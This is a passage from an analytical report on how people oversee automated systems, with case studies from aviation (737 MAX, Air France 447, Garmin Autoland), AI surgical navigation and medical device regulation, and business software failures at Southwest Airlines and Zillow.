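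Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, and its signs were clear: a turning trim wheel, a heavier control column and a falling nose. In the accidents, the faulty sensor not only caused the stabiliser to move but also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each of these warnings could lead a crew to a different checklist.

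The test therefore measured oversight of a failure that was much easier to recognise than the real one. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested surgeons on a single wrong label and then relied on them to notice one while an alarm was sounding and the patient was bleeding.

The pilots' training did not make up for this. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that a panel of international regulators concluded Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft from pilots and regulators. Indonesian investigators wrote that the Lion Air crew did not understand what was happening between them and the aircraft, or how to resolve it.

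### Three crews with the same fault

A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same 20-degree disagreement and the stick shaker active throughout. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

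This crew showed that a human overseer could overcome the fault. By briefly returning to the normal setting, the captain also showed that the motor was causing the problem. But the crew protected only their own flight. According to the NTSB account, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a third warning light, but the account does not mention the captain reporting the automatic nose-down movements. Bellamy (2019) writes that the Indonesian final report listed poor pilot reporting among the causes of the next day's crash, along with the misaligned sensor, inadequate training and failures by Boeing and the FAA. The report made 89 findings and did not single out one cause.

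After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Its left sensor soon read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right one. After two automatic nose-down movements, the crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest they used them.

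By then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down. Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim switches, so the pilots could not use them to reverse the stabiliser's movement. They had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder captured two short electric nose-up movements, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

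The Ethiopian crew noticed the problem, identified a remedy and tried it, but the remedy no longer fully worked. In the break-even calculation, this corresponds to a low value of *c*, the chance that an intervention corrects the error. The directive had made pilots more likely to diagnose the problem correctly, but the aircraft still left them little time to act on the diagnosis.

One success in three flights does not show how often pilots succeed, since investigators examined these flights because two of them ended in disaster. The NTSB did not assess the accident pilots' actions. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could cause before assuming that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear together.

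### Air France 447

Before Air France flight 447 crashed, the automation detected that it could not continue. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments.

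The computers detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling. This is similar to the abstention researchers want from AI tools. The table shows what happened next.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The pilot who was not flying says they have lost the speeds |
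| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. BEA investigators simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Much of the danger therefore came from the pilot's takeover.

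The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for turning off the remaining automatic guidance and setting a known nose angle and engine thrust. Neither co-pilot asked for it, although both had remarked on the loss of speed information. The cockpit's message screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message stated plainly that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot's disconnection warning was far more noticeable than the speed display, so the pilots knew they had to fly manually before they knew why the autopilot had disconnected.

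The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA gives several possible reasons. Two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may have seemed false. Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous warning began. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, had disappeared and then returned with an instruction to climb. The pilot flying may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust at one point, which would be consistent with that belief.

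The stall warning's design made the situation even harder to understand. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. In the deep stall, lowering the nose, the correct action, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while raising it could silence the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to a restarted warning by pulling the nose up.

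By the time the captain arrived, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. He had not seen what led to this, his colleagues could only tell him that they had tried everything, and the stall warning was stopping and starting. In Endsley's terms, the crew perceived many of the important facts, including the missing speeds and the loss of altitude, but did not comprehend that the aircraft was stalling.

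The accident fits the out-of-the-loop problem that Bainbridge described, since the crew had to take over in conditions that the autopilot could not handle. It does not show how much of their difficulty came from long periods of monitoring. BEA also found that neither co-pilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. A person overseeing an AI tool that abstains would need similar practice in taking over, and a clear statement of which input the tool had lost.

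Sometimes the automation works as set, but the crew has misunderstood the setting. Ong and colleagues cite Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but had unknowingly set it not to. They stopped checking their airspeed, which would have revealed the mistake.

### Garmin Autoland and the conscious pilots

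Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over an aircraft when its pilot cannot fly. It picks an airport based on factors such as runway size and weather, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example when the pilot has not touched the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure. More than 1,700 aircraft have the system, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

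Garmin's Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. People can lose consciousness in the thin air at that height, so a related Garmin system automatically began an emergency descent. Autoland then took control, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

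On the way, Autoland repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation" by radio, which was false. According to their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks immediately. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the company as saying that the crew left the system on because the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and they did not know why the pressure had failed. They also had to accept all of the system's functions or none. The company said the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

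Low cabin pressure is good evidence that pilots may soon be unconscious, but it does not establish that they are. The system responded to the pressure and could not account for the masks or what the pilots were thinking. It then presented its inference about the crew as fact to everyone listening. This was a failure of comprehension, but it did fairly little harm because the system erred on the side of caution. If the pilots had been unconscious, waiting for proof could have killed them.

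The mistake still affected how other people understood the situation. A nearby pilot heard one of the King Air's crew report the pressure loss through what sounded like an oxygen mask, and then heard no more from him. The airport's controller believed the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The Air Current described a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots said they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and another voice on the radio added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change the frequency.

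Regulators certified the 737 MAX on the assumption that its pilots would be prompt and capable, but certified Autoland on the assumption that there might be no capable pilot. Since an aircraft with unconscious pilots will probably crash, they accepted lower reliability from Autoland than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners. The approved flight manual limits Autoland's use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Two healthy pilots therefore left the flying to a system that its developers had justified as better than having no capable pilot.

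This does not prove that the pilots chose badly. US rules let a captain depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and flying by hand in those conditions also had risks. But the pilots were overseeing a system that was not designed to be supervised by a healthy crew. For example, Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual does not mention this. If another aircraft had blocked the runway, a pilot who did not know about this limitation might have waited too long to take over.

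The landing also did not test the pilots' oversight, because Autoland made no flying error for them to correct. The explanation of their decision comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending it. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating. The agency told The Air Current that it accepts the use of emergency systems to avert serious incidents if the equipment works as intended, and that its follow-up might include changes to training and procedures. Garmin said it was learning from the event and looking for ways to improve the system.

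### Malfunctions that crews handled

An accident report describes a failure of oversight almost by definition, because a crew that handles a malfunction usually lands safely and nobody investigates the flight in as much detail. To judge overseers fairly, researchers also need records of flights on which something went wrong and the crew handled it.

A US working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots concluded in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that pilots frequently reduce risks that the rest of the aviation system has let through, and that the system relies on them to do so. Its evidence came partly from observers who had sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five.

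The figure shows that dealing with faulty equipment is a routine part of the crew's job, which is not apparent from accident statistics. It is not a count of lives saved, because most of these malfunctions were probably minor, and many would not have caused an accident even if the crew had done nothing.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, disputes the use of accident statistics to argue for removing pilots. Analysts often attribute up to 80% of accidents to human error, but the paper argues that this figure describes a small and unrepresentative set of flights, and that the industry collects far less data on what people do to keep the others safe.

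Accident records can make crews look much less reliable than they are. Suppose that crews face 1,000 malfunctions a year that would each destroy the aircraft if nobody acted, and that they handle 990 of them. The accident record will contain ten crews that failed and none that succeeded, although crews handled 99% of the malfunctions. Now suppose an automatic system would prevent all ten of those accidents but mishandle 2% of the malfunctions that crews now manage. Replacing the pilots with this system would prevent ten accidents and cause about 20 new ones.

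Accident records also omit overseers' harmless mistakes, such as when a pilot disconnects a working autopilot for no good reason, then recovers and lands safely. A complete account would count needless interventions as well as successful ones.

In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA compared the flight with 13 others on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by about 1,000 feet.

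In 2003, the autopilot disconnected on another flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, as the Air France pilot later did. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft pitched violently for four minutes but stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

These cases suggest that the Air France crew's response was unusual, and that pilots can often manage an abrupt handover. They don't provide a success rate, because the investigators could study only flights with adequate records. Most of the failures were short. The pilots were also professionals who worked in pairs and trained regularly in simulators, so a warehouse planner or a lone doctor with a new AI tool may do much worse.

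BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not correctly identified the problem. In a wider set of crew accounts, many pilots had regarded the stall warning as inconsistent with the situation, as the Air France crew may have done. The crews succeeded mostly by keeping the aircraft steady until the readings returned.

Those successes helped to hide the danger. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew about the blocked probes and had begun to address the technical fault. But because a procedure existed and no crew had strayed far from its flight path, they thought the risk was under control and did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. An organisation can therefore overestimate how well people oversee a system if it counts only safe outcomes, or underestimate it if it counts only accidents.

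## Injury reports and clinical records of AI in surgery

Few operating theatres have an equivalent of an airliner's flight recorders, so most public evidence about AI tools and surgical injuries comes from short reports to a regulator, recall notices and lawsuits. Published accounts of successful use are also limited, and often cover only a few patients with no comparison group. These tools use machine learning, unlike the aircraft systems, but the machine learning did not necessarily cause the injuries.

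### Reports about the TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation into what happened next. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries the full text.

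Before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull by mistake. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

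Acclarent said the machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon chooses. That is mainly a planning function, whereas most of the injury reports concern locating the instrument, which a navigation system can do without machine learning. Adding AI could still have caused position errors, for instance if the new release also changed the tracking software, but the reports do not show that it did.

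### How a navigation error misleads a surgeon

Surgical navigation usually starts with a scan taken before the operation. The system matches the scan to the patient on the table, a step called registration. It then tracks the instrument, often with cameras or a magnetic field, and shows the position of its tip on the scan.

A registration error can shift every position on the display. If the software has the wrong dimensions for one instrument, only that instrument's position will be wrong. Suppose the display shows an instrument's tip 5 mm from a thin wall of bone with an artery behind it. If the tip is actually 5 mm closer than shown, it is already touching the wall, but the display looks normal.

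Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that such errors carry through to every later step. In the operations they reviewed, robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking the registration. In the group's earlier experiments on spinal surgery, people could tell larger registration errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. Another team's automatic checker failed in more than 6% of cases. The review does not cover sinus surgery, but sinus navigation depends on the same kind of alignment.

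A sinus surgeon can see the surface of the tissue through an endoscope, a thin camera, and can check the display by touching a visible landmark. But the endoscope cannot show an artery behind bone, and a display that is accurate at one landmark may be less accurate deeper in the head. Without a second source of information, the surgeon cannot tell whether the displayed position is correct.

Acclarent has acknowledged one error of this kind. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that certain software versions showed a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong position. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed an update. The recall covered 141 units, and the listed risks included fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

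The FDA lists the cause of the TruDi recall as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The recall therefore confirms that TruDi could display the wrong position, but not that machine learning was responsible. It also does not explain the two strokes in the lawsuits against Acclarent, both of which followed operations with a balloon.

### The lawsuits and the denials

The two stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on both, in June 2022 and May 2023, using a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Both lawsuits allege that a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, was damaged and that TruDi's AI contributed. The first patient's lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's notes, the surgeon did not realise how close he was to the artery. A protective order covers the notes, so Reuters could not check the lawyer's claim.

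The second lawsuit alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and had received more than $550,000 by the end of 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. These payments make him a less independent judge of the system than most of its users.

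Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when an adverse event occurred. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either the system or its AI.

Neither lawsuit appears to have reached a verdict. Reuters described both as ongoing in February 2026, and two later entries in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1436* (2026) and *Incident 1528* (2026), give the allegations and denials but no ruling. The Texas Court of Appeals ruled for Acclarent on an earlier petition by the first patient (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024), but its order does not address what caused the injury.

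### Why the reports cannot establish causes or rates

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may have trade secrets removed and cannot on their own show who or what was to blame. It sometimes receives several reports of one incident, so 100 reports may describe fewer than 100 incidents.

TruDi reports rose from fewer than three a year before AI was added to roughly 25 a year afterward, but this comparison is also limited because the figures do not include the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often in the later period, reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

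The FDA's files may also omit many errors, because a surgeon who notices a wrong position and works around it may never file a report. To isolate the effect of the AI, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without it, using stored records of the positions the system displayed.

Reuters also found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of these reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming, so most of the reports may have nothing to do with the AI.

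Even a report that names the AI's task can be hard to interpret. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain fully what went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 16 reports were correct.

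### How AI devices reach the US market

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The earlier product need not contain AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such comparisons, because the earlier device may have had little clinical testing itself. TruDi's recall record lists a 510(k) number.

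A product with no suitable predecessor can take the De Novo route, which requires its maker to show independently that it is safe and effective. TESSA, a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery, received De Novo classification in July 2026 (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). It uses AI to build a three-dimensional model from the patient's scan and overlays the model on the live video. The system must align the model with the patient, so surgeons will need a way to notice when the alignment is wrong.

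Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious complications. The count probably misses some studies, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries. Radiology software also makes up 78% of the list. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on such patient outcomes, about 98% would still have no such trial.

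The FDA also has fewer specialists to examine these products. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the agency still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting.

### What recalls add

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than individual reports, because the manufacturer usually acknowledges that something needs correcting, though the correction may be as minor as a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined recalls of AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, as did Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

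| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Connection with clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation | Makers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one |

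Lee and colleagues found 182 recall events among the 60 devices. The share of recalls that came within a year was about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns how early the recalls came, not how often devices were recalled, and the researchers describe recalls of AI devices as uncommon.

Both studies found fewer recalls among devices with clinical testing, but neither shows that more testing would have prevented the other recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software, and physical parts can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

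Ren and colleagues also found that problems of use, such as somebody not using the device as its manufacturer expected, were the most common kind reported for recalled devices. These problems were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. The researchers conclude that problems of use most often triggered recalls, but their data don't establish this, because a device can have one problem and be recalled for another. The counts are still some evidence that regulators should examine how people work with a device as well as how accurate its software is.

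### Live guidance in stomach surgery

*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on live AI guidance in keyhole operations to remove part or all of the stomach. A neural network outlines 11 kinds of instrument and seven organs on the video. It runs on a laptop and takes about 32 milliseconds per frame, and the surgeon can choose which outlines to display.

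Surgeons used the tool on 15 consecutive patients. Two had complications, a wound infection and abdominal bleeding, and neither needed another operation. The surgeons reported a low mental workload and no distracting delays. But with only 15 patients, the true complication rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The study shows that the tool can run during surgery without obvious disruption, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool makes surgery safer.

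The researchers say that the tool's occasional mistakes did no harm because surgeons kept making their own visual assessment and used the outlines only as extra confirmation. This is good oversight, but surgeons could not always do it as described. In the researchers' main example, a patient had dense scar tissue from an earlier stomach perforation, and the edge of the colon was indistinct on the ordinary screen. The AI outlined the colon, and the surgeon cut safely beside it. The tool was most useful there because the surgeon could not see the boundary well, but that also made its outline hard to check.

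In tests on videos from three other hospitals, the model recognised staplers and needle holders much better than the pancreas or the omentum, a fatty sheet that hangs from the stomach. Only about six in ten of the areas it marked as colon matched the surgeons' outlines closely enough to count as correct. One successful case is therefore weak evidence of how often surgeons could trust the model's outlines in similar patients.

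### The London brain-tumour operation

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London used AI guidance to remove an 11 mm tumour from a 48-year-old man. The tumour lay on the pituitary gland, close to the optic nerves and major blood vessels. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) reports that the system coloured these structures on the live video. Its developers had trained it on hundreds of surgical videos, but the hospital had previously used it only for research.

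The patient had been at risk of losing his sight. He woke up able to see clearly, was walking without glasses or a stick within a week, and returned to work. Health officials called the operation the first successful AI-assisted removal of a brain tumour.

Nobody can tell from one patient whether the AI made a difference, because surgeons also remove pituitary tumours successfully without it. TechSpot's account does not mention whether the system mislabelled anything or whether the surgeons disagreed with it. The operation was part of a clinical trial funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The trial could provide better evidence if it records such disagreements as well as outcomes.

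This operation also shows how publicity can skew which cases people hear about. The hospital released the details in August, after the patient had recovered, whereas TruDi operations came to public attention because patients were hurt. Comparing the two sets of cases therefore cannot show whether AI makes surgery safer. The SRT-H results cannot show this either, because the robot completed a step of gallbladder removal on pig organs rather than on a patient.

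### How widely surgeons use these tools

Live AI guidance still seems to be rare in some kinds of surgery. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries. Forty-two (79.2%) never used AI tools during surgery, five used them rarely, five sometimes and one often. Experienced surgeons used them no more than novices did.

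The researchers recruited the first participants at a course on keyhole stomach and oesophagus surgery, then asked them to pass the survey on to their teams. These participants may be more interested in new technology than most surgeons, in which case the true level of use would be even lower. The result gives little information about sinus, brain or joint surgery, where navigation is better established.

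Even so, about 87% of participants thought that AI could improve surgical performance, and 75.5% were confident about relying on clinically validated tools. Yet 83% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or lower. Participants most wanted help with recognising anatomy and detecting risks, and gave lower scores to advice on decisions. In Endsley's terms, they mainly wanted help with perception and preferred to do more of the comprehension themselves. An overlay can still mislead surgeons, as it did those who accepted most of the wrong incision suggestions in the Morais experiment.

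### Colonoscopy after AI

Regular use of an AI tool may also affect how well doctors work without it. The main evidence is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland had started using AI to find polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres started using it and the three months after.

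Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone would not easily explain a difference this large.

This may not be a loss of skill, even if the patients in the two periods were similar. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have become used to a marker on the screen and searched less carefully when it was absent.

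That explanation would still matter for oversight. A doctor who waits for a marker is less likely to find a growth that the AI has missed, even if their skill is intact. The study did not test this directly, because it measured examinations without AI. It also does not show whether the effect lasts, whether practice without AI would reverse it, or whether patients were harmed. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test both groups without it.

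### Who is responsible when the guidance is wrong

Surgeons carry much of the responsibility for AI's mistakes, regardless of how well they can oversee it. In June 2026, SAGES, the society that organised the critical view of safety competition, published a white paper on the subject, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in it that courts have set few precedents, but that surgeons generally accept final responsibility for the patient.

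A court can find a surgeon negligent for following a flawed AI recommendation that "a reasonably prudent surgeon" would have recognised as wrong. Judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Rejecting the AI's advice may not protect a surgeon either. In one survey, when a patient did badly, members of the public blamed clinicians no less for refusing an AI's advice to depart from standard care than for following it.

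Developers can be liable for defective design, poor testing or failing to warn users about known limits. Hospitals can be liable if they adopt an unsuitable system, neglect updates or keep using one that performs badly. Their contract may shift some of this risk, because companies can include disclaimers or clauses that make the other side pay.

The legal test depends on what a competent surgeon could have noticed, so it is hard to apply to the errors described here. If a navigation display gives no sign that the position is wrong, the surgeon has a reasonable defence, and the case against the developer or hospital may be stronger. If most competent surgeons would accept a wrong overlay, accepting it may not be negligent, even though the patient is injured. A surgeon whose oversight failed may therefore not be held liable, but that does not make later patients safer.

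Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that designers assume the surgeon will provide critical oversight, which can be undermined by automation bias and by the tendency to notice only outputs that confirm what one already believes. The white paper recommends that hospitals regularly audit each tool's performance and that developers build in limits on which patients it can be used for. It also suggests certifying surgeons for each tool and training them on its known failures. Surgeons who lacked that certification and did not tell the patient could then breach their duty to obtain informed consent, even if they operated competently.

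## Failures of scheduling, pricing and agent software

When software that runs a business fails, the result is usually cancelled flights, unsold houses or missing data. Much of the public evidence about these failures comes from the company responsible. In the cases below, an overseer often had the authority to step in but lacked current information, enough time or a way to undo the damage.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

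Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, Southwest Airlines cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). A severe winter storm started the disruption, but Southwest took much longer to recover than the weather alone would explain.

The airline used one program, nicknamed the Baker, to optimise the routes of aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, to assign crews. Murray (2023), president of the Southwest pilots' union, testified to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the Baker took little account of crews, so the two programs could produce contradictory plans. Neither his testimony nor the airline's describes machine learning in either program.

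At the same hearing, Southwest's chief operating officer explained how the crew problem grew (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights. The storm nearly shut down Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of the crews start work. When a crew missed its first flight, its later flights had no crew either, unless it could catch up. Schedulers had to record each change, and by 24 December they could not keep up. The software kept running, but it could not reassign crews without updated assignments.

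A backlog like this is damaging because it leaves the software planning from outdated records. Suppose schedulers can process 100 changes an hour but 150 arrive. After ten hours, 500 changes are waiting, and the newest will not enter the records for another five hours. The software may find the best plan for those records, but some of the crews in that plan will have moved or run out of legal working hours. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the technology was trying to solve "problems that were already in the past".

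In Endsley's terms, this was mainly a failure of perception. Crews had to tell schedulers where they were by phone, and Murray reports that the lines jammed and crews waited for hours. Schedulers then tracked crews by hand, which required even more calls. This manual method could not replace the software because it was slower and depended on the same missing information.

Murray's figures show how badly the airline lost track of its resources. It flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying. Nearly all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned when they were cancelled.

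Managers finally regained control by cutting flights. On 26 December they decided to cancel two-thirds of the schedule for the next three days, and Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December. Watterson considers the cuts a success, but Murray objects that managers made them without considering which crews were available, and so separated even more crews from their aircraft.

Managers could also have acted long before the storm. The union had warned about the scheduling system since 2014, and a similar breakdown in October 2021 had cost the airline $75 million. Jordan said that the breakdown during the storm "wasn't a technology event", while the union blames years of poor management and underinvestment. Murray notes that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that Southwest's procedures and combination of systems mattered more than any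 fault in that program.

The government's order does not settle the dispute. It imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for late refunds, late flight notifications and inadequate phone support, and Southwest denied breaking the law. The department closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without reaching a conclusion.

The US Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million that Southwest owed the Treasury, because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including new optimisers to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The department credits this investment for Southwest's rise to third place among ten large US airlines for punctuality. However, Watterson had reported that Southwest also ranked third in January 2023, while the crew software upgrade was still in progress. Punctuality over several months is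 a weak test of how an airline would handle another mass cancellation.

IndiGo, an Indian airline, had a comparable collapse in December 2025, cancelling more than 2,500 flights in three days. The Wire reports that an official inquiry blamed several factors, including "over-optimisation of operations", deficient software support and poor management oversight. According to Scroll.in's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions*, the inquiry also found that the airline had failed to adequately implement new rules on pilots' duty and rest. It had also cut the spare time in its crew rosters by trying to get the most out of crews and aircraft, which resembles the operating-theatre schedule with no buffer.

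### Zillow's home-buying programme, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, launched a business in 2018 that bought houses, renovated them and resold them. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous* explains that its pricing algorithm, trained on past sales, had to forecast prices three to six months ahead to allow time for renovation and resale. The pandemic changed house prices and the supply of building materials, so past sales became less useful for predicting future prices. This was an example of distribution shift and, in Endsley's terms, a failure of projection.

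According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the previous quarter, but sold only 3,032. It made an average gross loss of $80,771 per house sold. In November, the company announced that it would close its house-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that Zillow could not predict prices accurately enough for this to be "a safe business to be in".

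Zillow's problems came from management decisions as well as forecasting. The Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) reports that managers were worried earlier that year about missing their target for purchases and falling behind a competitor, Opendoor. Under their plan, called Project Ketchup, Zillow would offer well above the market value estimated by its algorithm and analysts. Managers had in effect overridden both the software and the analysts who oversaw it. The analysts could still estimate a house's value, but their estimate no longer limited what the company would pay.

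Evidence from outside the company also suggests that Zillow paid high prices. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 houses that Zillow had listed for sale. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the houses had gained an average of 27% a year since their previous sale, while houses across the city had gained about 6% a year over five years. This comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because the study covered only houses Zillow had not yet resold, and the five-year average includes years before the pandemic boom.

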